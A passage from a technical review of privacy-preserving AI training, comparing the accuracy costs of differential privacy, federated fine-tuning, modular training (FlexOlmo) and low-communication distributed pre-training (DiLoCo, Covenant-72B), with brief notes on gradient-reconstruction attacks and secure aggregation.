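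The loss is larger when DP covers pre-training. On the science articles, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, against 50.4% of Gemma 3 1B's. On the AI articles, the scores were 43.2% and 51.9%. Ramesh and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. It scored 50.3% on science and 49.4% on AI, so different training data can't explain most of VaultGemma's shortfall. On science, VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), even though VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles, which are newer than GPT-2.

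### How often must a fact appear?

Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to find out how much repetition a private model needs to learn a fact. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the training data. A fact counted as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

Without noise, the pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it needed 60 repetitions to learn a fact. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, even the most frequent ones, which appeared 900 times in total.

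For ε = 1311, the researchers say in one passage that the pre-trained model needed 30 repetitions to learn a fact, and in another that it needed 7. Seven is more likely to be right, because a GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30, and they found that the pre-trained model needed fewer. With any stricter privacy budget, the randomly initialized model learned no facts.

These thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs. The experiment used five facts at each of six frequencies, for a total of only 580 examples per pass, in batches of 64. At ε = 13 the noise multiplier was 0.7, so the noise-batch ratio was about 1 in 90, roughly 9,000 times VaultGemma's. VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2, but a developer with only a few hundred records would be much closer to the experiment's conditions.

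### Do smaller groups always lose more?

The loss becomes a question of fairness when the rare cases are groups of people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and DP reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. With DP, a model that classified tweets as positive or negative lost much more accuracy on African-American English, which had 1,000 training examples, than on Standard American English, which had 60,000.

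Feldman's theory predicts such gaps. In one example, two groups are equally hard to learn, but one contributes 50,000 examples and the other 10,000. A limit on memorization that corresponds to an ε of about 1.8 raises the error rate by at least 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one.

Private training does not always widen the gaps in performance between groups. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues fine-tuned a network pre-trained on public photographs, using 377,000 chest X-rays at ε = 8. The private model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it) was 79.5%, against 81.1% without DP. Gaps between patients grouped by age, sex and race were not systematically larger in the private model. The researchers attribute the larger gaps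 in earlier studies to less accurate private models, though they warn that a group may need a minimum size for this result to hold.

The type of group may matter as much as the quality of training. An X-ray of an older woman looks much like other X-rays, so the model can learn most of what it needs from other patients. Images of other digits help much less with reading an 8. This fits Feldman's condition that memorization matters when the rest of the data doesn't help.

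In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested whether better settings are enough to close the accuracy gap between groups. They trained small networks on six datasets at ε = 5. With the settings that worked best without DP, DP widened the gap on four datasets. Choosing settings for DP improved overall accuracy on all six, but it narrowed the gap on only three and eliminated DP's effect on the gap on only one.

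They also found that the answer depends on the measure. On an income-prediction dataset, DP widened the gap between men and women in accuracy but not in AUC. The X-ray study's finding about AUC therefore doesn't rule out unequal losses in accuracy.

Developers can also train for fairness directly. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) includes results by Pannekoek and Spigler on the same income data at a very strict ε of 0.1. Adding a fairness requirement to a private network reduced the gap between groups' rates of high-income predictions from 13.6 to 4.8 percentage points and lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 83.0%. However, similar prediction rates don't guarantee similar accuracy across groups. Feldman suggests using a different privacy budget for each group, but a small group would then need weaker privacy to get better predictions.

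### Can retrieval supply the missing facts?

A privately trained model could look up rare public facts instead of storing them. With retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents when someone asks a question and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. If those documents came from an encyclopedia, the lookup would expose nothing about anyone that the encyclopedia doesn't already reveal.

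Apparently no one has measured how much of VaultGemma's factual loss retrieval would recover, and the model's short input limit leaves little room for retrieved text. Retrieval also helps less with skills than with facts. For example, a passage about a rare disease doesn't teach a model to recognize the disease on a scan.

Retrieval from private documents brings back the risk of leaks, because attackers can write prompts that make a model repeat the passages it has retrieved (Tang and Wang, 2026, *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Ordinary access controls may be enough when one doctor is looking up a patient's file, but if many people can query a shared collection of records, the answers themselves need protection.

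Adding DP at this stage can make the retrieved text less useful and so increase the risk of hallucination. Tang and Wang's method generates several responses, privately selects their most frequent keywords, and puts only those into the final prompt. This favors information that several documents share, so a fact from a single record will probably still be lost.

The little evidence on accuracy points the same way. Ramesh and colleagues cite a finding by Joo and colleagues (2026) that private retrieval systems hallucinate more, apparently because noise makes the word probabilities more even and increases the conflict between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training. The experiments in *PEARL*, a proposed method for private text generation, linked such conflict to both hallucination and leaks of personal information.

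## What does federated training cost when each owner keeps its data?

Federated training usually lowers a model's accuracy by one or two points compared with training on the same data in one place, a much smaller loss than differential privacy tends to cause. The loss grows when the owners' data differ, and it reached 16 to 25 points in experiments with real robots. Most of these results come from systems that don't protect the updates owners send, which can reveal the owners' data.

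### Client drift

In federated averaging, each client trains its own copy of the model for many steps before a server averages the copies. If the clients' data differ, each copy moves toward the parameters that suit its own client, and the average may suit none of them. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) calls this client drift.

Suppose two hospitals with the same number of records train a model that has one parameter, x. Hospital A's loss is x², which is lowest at x = 0. Hospital B's loss is 4(x − 10)², which is lowest at x = 10 and rises four times as fast as A's as x moves away from its best value. Training on the pooled data would minimize the average of the two losses, giving x = 8.

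The result of federated averaging depends on how long the hospitals train between exchanges. In each step, a hospital computes the slope of its own loss at x and subtracts a tenth of that slope from x. The slope is 2x for A and 8(x − 10) for B.

- With one step per round, starting from x = 5, A moves to 4 and B to 9, so the average is 6.5. Further rounds bring it to 8.
- With ten steps per round, x settles near 5.3.
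- If both hospitals train until their own loss stops falling, A returns 0 and B returns 10. The average is 5 in every round, however many rounds follow.

The average loss is 62.5 at x = 5 and 40 at x = 8. Smaller steps help. With ten steps per round, each a tenth as large, x settles near 7.6, but each round makes less progress.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift can slow federated averaging even if every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at every step. In the worst case, the error left after R rounds is at least proportional to (G/R)², where G measures how much the clients' gradients differ. If G doubles, training can therefore need twice as many rounds to reach the same error.

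Their remedy, SCAFFOLD, corrects each local step. A client keeps an estimate of its own gradient and receives an estimate of the average gradient across all clients. It then subtracts its own estimate from each step's gradient and adds the average. In the example, at x = 8 the slope is 16 for A and −16 for B, and the average is 0. After the correction both slopes are 0, so both hospitals stay at the best shared value. SCAFFOLD requires clients to send about twice as much data and to store their estimates between rounds.

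Other remedies change less. FedProx adds a penalty when a client's model moves far from the one the server sent, and FedAdam adapts the size of the server's updates. Developers can also keep part of each client's model local instead of sharing it.

### Robots, and why pre-training helps

A model that has already learned most of what it needs requires smaller changes to its weights during fine-tuning, so the copies trained by different owners tend to diverge less. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three pre-trained models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They divided 40 simulated tasks among eight clients, five each, and tested every model on all 40.

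| Model | Parameters | Robot data in pre-training | Success, pooled | Success, federated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3.2 billion | over 10,000 hours | 97.00% | 97.50% | +0.50 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | thousands of hours | 96.75% | 91.00% | −5.75 |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | about 100 hours | 90.00% | 75.25% | −14.75 |

Duan and colleagues attribute the differences to pre-training. π0.5 needed only small changes to learn the new tasks, so its eight copies stayed similar and averaged well. SmolVLA's copies had to change much more, each toward its own five tasks. This explanation is consistent with client drift, but three models are too few to prove it, particularly as SmolVLA is also about a seventh the size of the others. Federated training's half-point lead with π0.5 amounts to two of 400 trials, and each federated score is the run's best from any round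 tested, so it is safer to treat the two methods as equal for that model.

The remedies for drift did not help here. With π0.5 and 100 rounds each, FedAdam reached 96.25% and FedProx 94.25%, both below plain federated averaging. FedProx's penalty probably limited changes that the clients' tasks required. Letting each client keep its own version of the part of SmolVLA that generates movements raised the model's success rate on the clients' own tasks to 85.75%, but it left no usable shared model for a new client, because the server's copy failed at every task.

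All the clients in the simulation had the same robot, but real clients' robots differ. When Duan and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to stack colored cubes with real robot arms, the federated model succeeded in 55.0% of trials with two sites, compared with 70.8% for the pooled model. With three sites, the federated model succeeded in 43.3% and the pooled model in 67.8%. Every site used the same type of arm, but calibration and the way people operated the arms differed so much that the wrist angles recorded at two of the sites didn't overlap. The federated model usually reached for the right cube and then failed to grip or place it precisely. Strong pre-training was evidently not enough to overcome such differences.

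Averaging had one benefit in simulation. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects, the federated π0.5 succeeded in 43.25% of trials and the one trained on pooled data in 22.50%. They suggest averaging cancels out positions that only one client's copy of the model has memorized.

### Language models for medicine and finance

Federated fine-tuning of language models has come closer to pooled training. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Fed-MedLoRA+ to train the open model Llama 3.1 8B to find diseases, drugs, tests and treatments in clinical notes. Each site sends the server only small LoRA adapters, about 0.5% of the model's parameters, and the server applies weights meant to account for differences between sites. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with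 the share of all correct items in the notes that the model found.

With two real collections of notes as clients, the federated model scored 85.0 out of 100 on the first and 86.6 on the second, while a model trained on the pooled notes scored 85.6 and 87.0. When a third client with different notes joined, the score on the first collection fell to 80.3 with federated training and 84.0 with pooled training. This widened the gap on that collection from 0.6 points to 3.7. On the other two collections, the gap was about one point or less.

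Both methods beat training at a single site, especially on the harder task of linking related items, such as a test and its result. In the two-site experiment, the federated model scored 86.0 on this task for the first collection, while models trained at one site averaged 64.8.

Li, Chen and colleagues also simulated up to ten sites with a smaller, one-billion-parameter model. The federated model stayed nearly level with pooled training up to five sites. At ten, it scored 3.9 points lower than pooled training at finding items and 7.5 points lower at linking them, though on one collection it still beat single-site training by 21.8 points at linking. They created the sites by shuffling the three collections together and splitting them at random, so every site had much the same mix of notes. Ten real hospitals would differ more, so the loss would probably be larger.

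*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) covers more models and tasks. This benchmark comes from Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated training platform. MedQA and MedMCQA consist of medical exam questions, while FPB and FiQA-SA test whether a model can classify financial texts as positive, negative or neutral. The table shows average accuracy across all the models tuned with LoRA (nine on the medical tests and seven on the financial ones), with five simulated institutions.

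| Test | One institution alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 53.3% | 63.0% | 63.7% |
| MedMCQA | 51.2% | 66.1% | 68.3% |
| FPB | 63.3% | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| FiQA-SA | 69.9% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

Federated training lost at most about two points on average and gained 10 to 21 points over training alone. Individual results varied more. The medical model FineMedLM-o1 lost 12 points on MedMCQA with LoRA but only 2.5 with a more compact version of LoRA, so a single run is weak evidence.

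These shards were not random, but the differences between them were artificial. In the medical tests, institutions differed in how often the right answer was A, B, C or D, whereas real hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and ways of writing notes. The setup may also exaggerate the benefit of federated training, because a model trained only at an institution where B is usually right may simply learn to favor B.

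### What hospitals have found

Medicine has the most evidence from real institutions. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 articles with 8,149 comparisons of decentralized models, such as federated ones, with models trained on pooled data or at a single site. Where both the decentralized and the pooled model were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, according to a summary of the results in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026).

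Pooled training did better than decentralized training in 78% of comparisons on measures such as accuracy, which require a cut-off between "ill" and "healthy", but in only 51% on ranking measures such as AUC. This suggests that some of the loss from decentralized training comes from a badly placed cut-off, which a hospital might be able to correct using data from its own patients. Decentralized training was more accurate than single-site training in 83% of comparisons. Where the single-site model had been too poor for clinical use, the median gain was between 7.6 and 27 points.

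The largest imaging study, *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022), trained a model across 71 institutions to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. According to *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones improved by about 25% over the publicly available model that the project started from. That figure shows how much the additional data helped, but the study didn't measure the loss against pooled training. An earlier study of the same kind, *Federated learning in medicine*, did include a pooled baseline, and its federated model reached 99% of that baseline's quality with ten institutions.

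Federated training sometimes causes larger losses. *Federated Learning for Thyroid Ultrasound Image Analysis to Protect Personal Information* compared federated and pooled training for five networks, using 8,457 images from six institutions. AUCs ranged from 78.9% to 87.6% with federated training and were about four points higher with pooled training, at 82.6% to 91.6%. *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of several kinds of medical data, found gaps of no more than about 1.5% on most datasets but nearly 7% on a large set of chest X-rays.

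Federated models sometimes outperform pooled ones. In *Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics*, the federated model had an AUC of 91.3% on images from outside the project, against 90.5% for the pooled one. Averaging may keep a model from fitting the quirks of one site, as it seems to have done for the robots. Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, offer the same explanation for their federated model's higher overlap score at three German university hospitals (0.754 against 0.719), but they had only 12 training cases, all from public data, so chance could easily explain the difference.

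Federated training can also come close to pooled training because pooling itself achieves little. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three health systems. Federated training came close to pooled training, but pooled training was only modestly better than training on all of one system's own records. The shared models helped most where a system had few records, so a large hospital may have little to gain from either method.

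Average scores can also hide losses on unusual patients, as they do under differential privacy. *Federated training performs as well as centralized for 3D Latent Diffusion* (2026) trained a model across five sites to generate artificial brain scans. The scans were as realistic as those from pooled training and showed the intended diagnosis as reliably, but they included fewer of the atypical brains found in real patients, possibly because averaging favors the anatomy common to all the sites.

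### FlexOlmo: separate modules

Owners can avoid averaging altogether by training separate parts of a model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe such a system from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. It works as follows:

1. Ai2 trains a seven-billion-parameter language model on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the model's feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time, and trains the duplicate on its own data. This duplicate is the owner's module, or "expert". The rest of the model stays frozen.
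3. During this training, the module works side by side with the frozen public layers, so it learns to cooperate with them. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that describes which text the module suits.
4. Ai2 joins the modules into one model. For each token and layer, a router compares these lists of numbers with the text and activates the most suitable modules.

Each owner trains its module separately and sends it once, whereas even methods for pre-training across distant sites require occasional exchanges. An owner can also withdraw later, because removing its module removes the influence of its data without retraining.

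Shi and colleagues tested a version of FlexOlmo with modules for math, code and educational text. The public model averaged 36.9 on 24 tests, and FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. The best earlier method of combining separately trained models reached 43.4. A model of the same design trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5, so FlexOlmo achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from pooling the data. The largest loss was in code, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3 and the jointly trained model scored 27.0.

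However, the jointly trained model used twice as much computation as FlexOlmo. With equal computation, it could process only half the data and scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo. The right baseline depends on whether the competitor is short of computation. A wealthy developer with free access to the data would train the model that scored 51.5.

With all seven modules, FlexOlmo raised the public model's average on a wider set of 31 tests from 42.4 to 52.4, a 24% improvement. The paper reports an average improvement of 41%, which doesn't match either set of averages. This version has 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active for each token, so it takes much more compute to run than the original model.

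The experiments only simulated private owners, using existing data sorted by topic. Each simulated owner trained on 50 billion tokens, which takes more text and computing power than many hospitals have. The design also worked less well in the later stage of training that teaches a model to chat or use tools. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that the frozen shared layers held the modules back at that stage. It instead let each owner change the shared layers too and then averaged the owners' versions, which brings back a step from federated averaging.

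### What the updates reveal

An owner that keeps its records can still reveal them through the updates it sends to the server. In a network layer that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the gradient of each weight for a single training example equals the constant's gradient times the matching input. If the inputs are 3 and 5 and the constant's gradient is 0.2, the weights' gradients are 0.6 and 1.0. A server that receives this update can recover the inputs by dividing the weights' gradients by 0.2.

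When a batch contains several examples, their gradients are added together, so simple division no longer works, but stronger attacks still can. *SOMP* (2026) cites an earlier method, DAGER, that can reconstruct entire batches of text exactly from a language model's combined gradients. SOMP's own attack improves most on previous ones when the texts are long and the batches are large. In federated averaging, clients send the result of many training steps instead of one gradient, which probably makes reconstruction harder but does not rule it out.

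Training only small adapters does not make the data safe either. DAGER works on LoRA only if the batch contains no more tokens than the adapter's rank (its narrow dimension), which is typically between 1 and 64. In *MineGrad* (2026), a dishonest server gets around this limit by designing both the pre-trained model and the adapters it sends out so that the updates expose the client's data. If a hospital got its base model from a source it trusts, the attacker could design only the adapters.

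Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server and reveals only their sum. If one hospital's update is 0.2 and another's is 0.6, they can secretly agree on a random number, say 37.1. The first hospital adds it and sends 37.3, and the second subtracts it and sends −36.5. The server can't recover either update from these messages, but they add up to 0.8, the correct total. With more clients, every pair can agree on its own number. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which the sites encrypt their parameters and the server combines them without decrypting them.

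Secure aggregation barely reduces accuracy, because the server computes the same average apart from rounding, but it takes more computation and communication. It also can't hide two hospitals' updates from each other if they are the only participants, because each can subtract its own update from the total. The finished model can still repeat what it memorized. Shi and colleagues tested this for FlexOlmo, which shares whole modules rather than updates, by prompting it with the openings of 10,000 documents from the math data. It reproduced 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data. They recommend that owners of sensitive data train their modules with differential privacy.

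Few of the results above come from systems that use any of these protections. Duan and colleagues describe none for their robots' updates, and Sherpa.ai's benchmark explicitly leaves out secure aggregation and differential privacy. The FlexOlmo scores come from modules trained without differential privacy. The brain-imaging system that Kurian and colleagues describe does encrypt its updates, and they report that such systems often come close to the accuracy of models trained on pooled data.

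The main Fed-MedLoRA+ results also come from adapters without added noise. In a separate two-site test, Li, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the adapters of a simpler version of their method. The largest amount lowered F1 by about 5%, but the amount of noise alone doesn't determine ε.

Noise strong enough to hide individual records can lower accuracy far more than federated training does. In *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, the best models in a simulated federation were 99% to 100% as accurate as models trained on pooled data at telling normal scans from abnormal ones. Adding differential privacy lowered accuracy by 10 to 50 points, depending on the task and the network. The researchers attribute the drop to heavy noise and a basic training method, and cite a more refined method that lost only 3 to 5 points on other medical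 images.

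## Can large models be pre-trained across distant sites without loss?

Developers can pre-train a language model across several distant sites with almost no loss of quality, at least if every site uses the same kind of text. In controlled tests of models with 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, splitting the work among two or four sites changed the loss by less than half a percent, although smaller models lost more quality. Nearly all of these tests used public text, shuffled and divided among the sites, so they measure the effect of distributing the computation but not the effect of keeping private datasets separate.

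Distance matters because ordinary pre-training requires every chip to exchange gradients with the others after each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years over typical internet connections. Distributed pre-training avoids this delay by having the sites exchange updates only rarely.

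### How DiLoCo works

The best-studied method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It repeats these steps:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own share of the text, often for 30 to 500 steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones and sends the difference.
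4. An "outer" optimizer treats the average difference as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters.
5. The sites replace their copies with the result and continue.

Suppose a parameter starts at 5.0, and after 30 steps it is 4.6 at one site and 4.8 at another. The differences are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. Subtracting that from 5.0 gives 4.7, the same result as federated averaging. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves faster. Each site also keeps its local optimizer's running averages of past gradients between rounds, which the usual federated methods discard.

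*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the connections between sites must be. Ordinary training of a ten-billion-parameter model needs about 105 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing at least half the time, while DiLoCo needs 1.4 if the sites exchange updates every 100 steps.

### The loss by model size and number of sites

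Charles and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using both ordinary training and DiLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps. They tuned each method separately and trained both on the same amount of web text. They then used the patterns they found to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of ordinary training.

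| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | One site | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not given |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not given |

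The differences are also small in practical terms. By the researchers' formula for ordinary training, a ten-billion-parameter model trained across four sites has the same loss as a model about 3% smaller trained with 6% less computation. With eight sites and 2.4 billion parameters, the equivalent is a model 11% smaller trained with 20% less computation.

The researchers predicted that DiLoCo with two sites would reach a lower loss than ordinary training above several billion parameters. They had fitted L = A · N^(−α) to each method, where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. The fits gave A = 18.129 and α = 0.0953 for ordinary training, and A = 18.768 and α = 0.0969 for two-site training. The curves cross at around 2.5 billion parameters, but the exponents are so close that rounding alone could move this point by billions. In the four- and ten-billion-parameter runs, two-site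 training had a loss about 0.2% below that of ordinary training, which supported the prediction.

The prediction for four sites was less accurate. The same kind of formula puts their crossover at around four billion parameters and predicts a small advantage at ten billion, but the actual loss at that size was 0.3% higher than with ordinary training. The gap shrank steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters and then stopped shrinking. This may be because the researchers didn't tune the settings of the two largest models directly, or because such small differences vary from run to run. The results don't show that the gap disappears with scale for every number of sites.

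DiLoCo also outperformed ordinary training when run at only one site, where it saves no communication. The outer optimizer evidently improves training slightly, and a developer with a single data center could use it too. One-site DiLoCo is therefore the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of distance. Compared with that baseline at ten billion parameters, two sites have exactly the same loss, and four sites have a loss about 0.5% higher.

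Less frequent exchanges raised the loss somewhat, but by less in larger models. The pattern across methods also held when Charles and colleagues trained on 4 and 16 times as much text per parameter, as developers often do to get a better small model.

### Sites that don't wait for each other

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to finish its steps before the next round can begin, so one broken or slow machine delays them all. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement. A central program waits briefly, then merges whatever updates have arrived, while the other groups of chips continue training. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text.

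They tested it on a five-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, trained on a trillion tokens of text and image data. With eight separate groups of chips, the model averaged 69.8% on seven text tests and 58.8% on seven image tests, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. The 0.3-point gap on text is probably noise, because the text averages moved by up to 0.4 points when the researchers simulated different rates of hardware failure. The two methods also performed about equally at nine billion parameters and in models that activate only some of their parameters for each token.

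In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each broke down about once a year, ordinary training spent 58% of the available time on useful work, compared with 88% for the decoupled system. A company with one huge data center could therefore want DiLoCo to lose less time to failures, even if distance and privacy were not concerns.

The short wait mattered when some chips were slower than others. In a smaller test, the model averaged 54.4% on text when the program waited for all eight groups, but only 51.4% when it merged updates as soon as one group reported. Waiting briefly for the others raised the score to 55.3% without leaving any chips idle. A federation of hospitals or companies with unequal computers would face the same problem.

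### Did Photon beat ordinary training?

An earlier project appeared to show a large gain from distributed training. In *Photon*, Sani, Iacob and colleagues (2024) pre-trained a seven-billion-parameter model at sites in Utah, Texas, Quebec and Maharashtra, which exchanged parameters every 500 steps. The model's perplexity on held-out web text was 17% lower than with ordinary training (13.8 compared with 16.6).

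But the ordinary run was a weak baseline. The published settings list a batch size of 1,024 sequences for the ordinary run and for each of the four federated sites, so the sites together processed four times as much text per step. If both runs took the same number of steps, the federated model received four times as much training overall. Photon's timings also suggest that the baseline was weak, because the federated run needed 1.9 times as many hours of computation on the same number of chips to reach equal perplexity. It finished sooner, in an estimated 96 hours instead of 148, only because ordinary training over a ten-gigabit connection spent two-thirds of its time on communication.

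Both models also performed poorly for their size. The ordinary model's perplexity of 16.6 is close to the 16.2 that Charles and colleagues got from a model with 335 million parameters, on text from the same web collection. The comparison is rough because the two projects divided text into tokens differently, but that is unlikely to account for a twentyfold difference in size. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the federated model scored 26.3%, barely better than guessing. Photon showed in 2024 that a model of this size could be trained across continents, but a well-trained ordinary model would probably have closed or reversed the gap.

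### Training over the open internet

Other groups have trained larger models over ordinary internet connections. INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model from 2024, was trained on a trillion tokens across up to 14 machines using DiLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join or leave at any time, and an average of about 17 participants contributed to each round.

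Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then sent a compressed update. It sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send every number at 32 bits, a more than 146-fold reduction. The participant kept most of what it had left out and added it to the next update, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send. Exchanging updates took about 70 seconds per round, which left the chips computing for 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1's chips computed for about 82% of the time, even though its machines exchanged updates only every 100 steps.

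The table compares the two models with three trained in data centers. Lidin and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, without giving the models worked examples.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 41.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 73.8 |
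| PIQA | 77.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 78.7 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 76.2 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 69.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 44.2 |
| Average | 57.7 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 61.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 and slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uncontrolled, because the models differ in their training text, tokenizers and training recipes. LLaMA-2-70B had the advantage of more computation, nearly 1.8 times as much as Covenant-72B by the usual estimate. Covenant-72B benefited from a newer collection of web text and a final phase of higher-quality data, about a quarter of which was instruction-following examples. These differences could easily hide a loss of several points from distributed training, or make it look as if there was one.

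The baselines are also old, as LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of an AI newsletter, said that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in those years but that it seemed a bit old-fashioned in 2026. The five-billion-parameter model of Douillard and colleagues shows how far the field had moved. With a sixteenth of the computation, it slightly outscored Covenant-72B on both ARC tests, though it was six points behind on HellaSwag and eight on WinoGrande. The two groups may have run the tests differently, so these gaps are approximate.

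Covenant-72B probably lags behind current models mostly because of its small budget and simple recipe. Its twenty participants had eight chips each, or 160 in total, while leading developers use many thousands. In Google's controlled experiments, infrequent communication caused no loss large enough to explain a lag of years.

A more recent project, Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, extended distributed pre-training to a hundred billion parameters. Macrocosmos notes that in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B every participant had to hold the whole model, which excludes anyone without expensive hardware. Its own system, IOTA, instead divides a model's layers among the participants. This lowers the hardware requirement, but the participants must pass each other intermediate results computed from the training text, which would be a new way for private data to leak.

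### What is known about separate private data

The large runs avoided the main difficulty of federated training, which is that data differs between sites. Charles and colleagues divided every batch evenly among the sites, and Photon's large models were trained on random shares of one web collection. Client drift stays small when all sites have the same mix of text, but the records of hospitals, banks and government agencies differ in subject, style and often language.

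Covenant-72B's design would also be unsuitable for private data. To catch participants who copy others' work, a validator tests whether each update improves predictions on the text assigned to that participant, so the validator needs access to that text. Participants also upload their updates to storage that all the others can access, and updates can reveal the data used to compute them.

A small study found much worse results from training on separate datasets. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training*, Großer, Heuer and colleagues (2026) used a 16-million-parameter model and eight categories of public text, with 100 simulated clients per category. Each client held 1,024 passages of at most 128 tokens. A model trained on the pooled text reached a perplexity of 89. The 26 federated models, which differed in how the researchers chose their settings, ranged from 216 to 384, or about 2.4 to 4.3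 times as high.

A few large institutions would probably lose less than these figures suggest. The model was tiny, and 800 clients with so little text each are more like phones than hospitals. The wide range among the federated models also suggests that poor settings caused part of the loss. Because the study has no federated run with shuffled text, we can't separate the effect of differences between the clients' data from the effect of having so many small clients.

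The study mainly tested how researchers should measure such losses. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the pooled model scored 51.9, the best federated model 52.3 and the worst 52.5. Models fine-tuned from random parameters, with no pre-training, scored between 50.9 and 52.6. Fine-tuning had hidden the entire difference. Without fine-tuning, ranking the models by how well they predicted the GLUE text gave almost the same order as the original perplexities. A developer who reports only fine-tuned scores could therefore miss a large loss from federated pre-training.

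Photon's experiments with different data at each site were more encouraging. Sani and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with between 4 and 16 clients, each holding text from one source, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers or books. When every client took part in every round, training went much as it did with shuffled text, though adding clients sped it up less. When only some clients took part, progress was more erratic. Their earlier paper on the same system, *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024), argued that differences between clients' data matter much less for large language models than for the small models in most federated research. Similarly, the smallest model lost the most in Duan and colleagues' robot experiments, though it had also had the least pre-training.

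FlexOlmo is only indirect evidence about pre-training across distant sites. It kept about three-quarters of the improvement from pooling different kinds of text, but its simulated data owners all started from a model that Ai2 had already pre-trained in one place.

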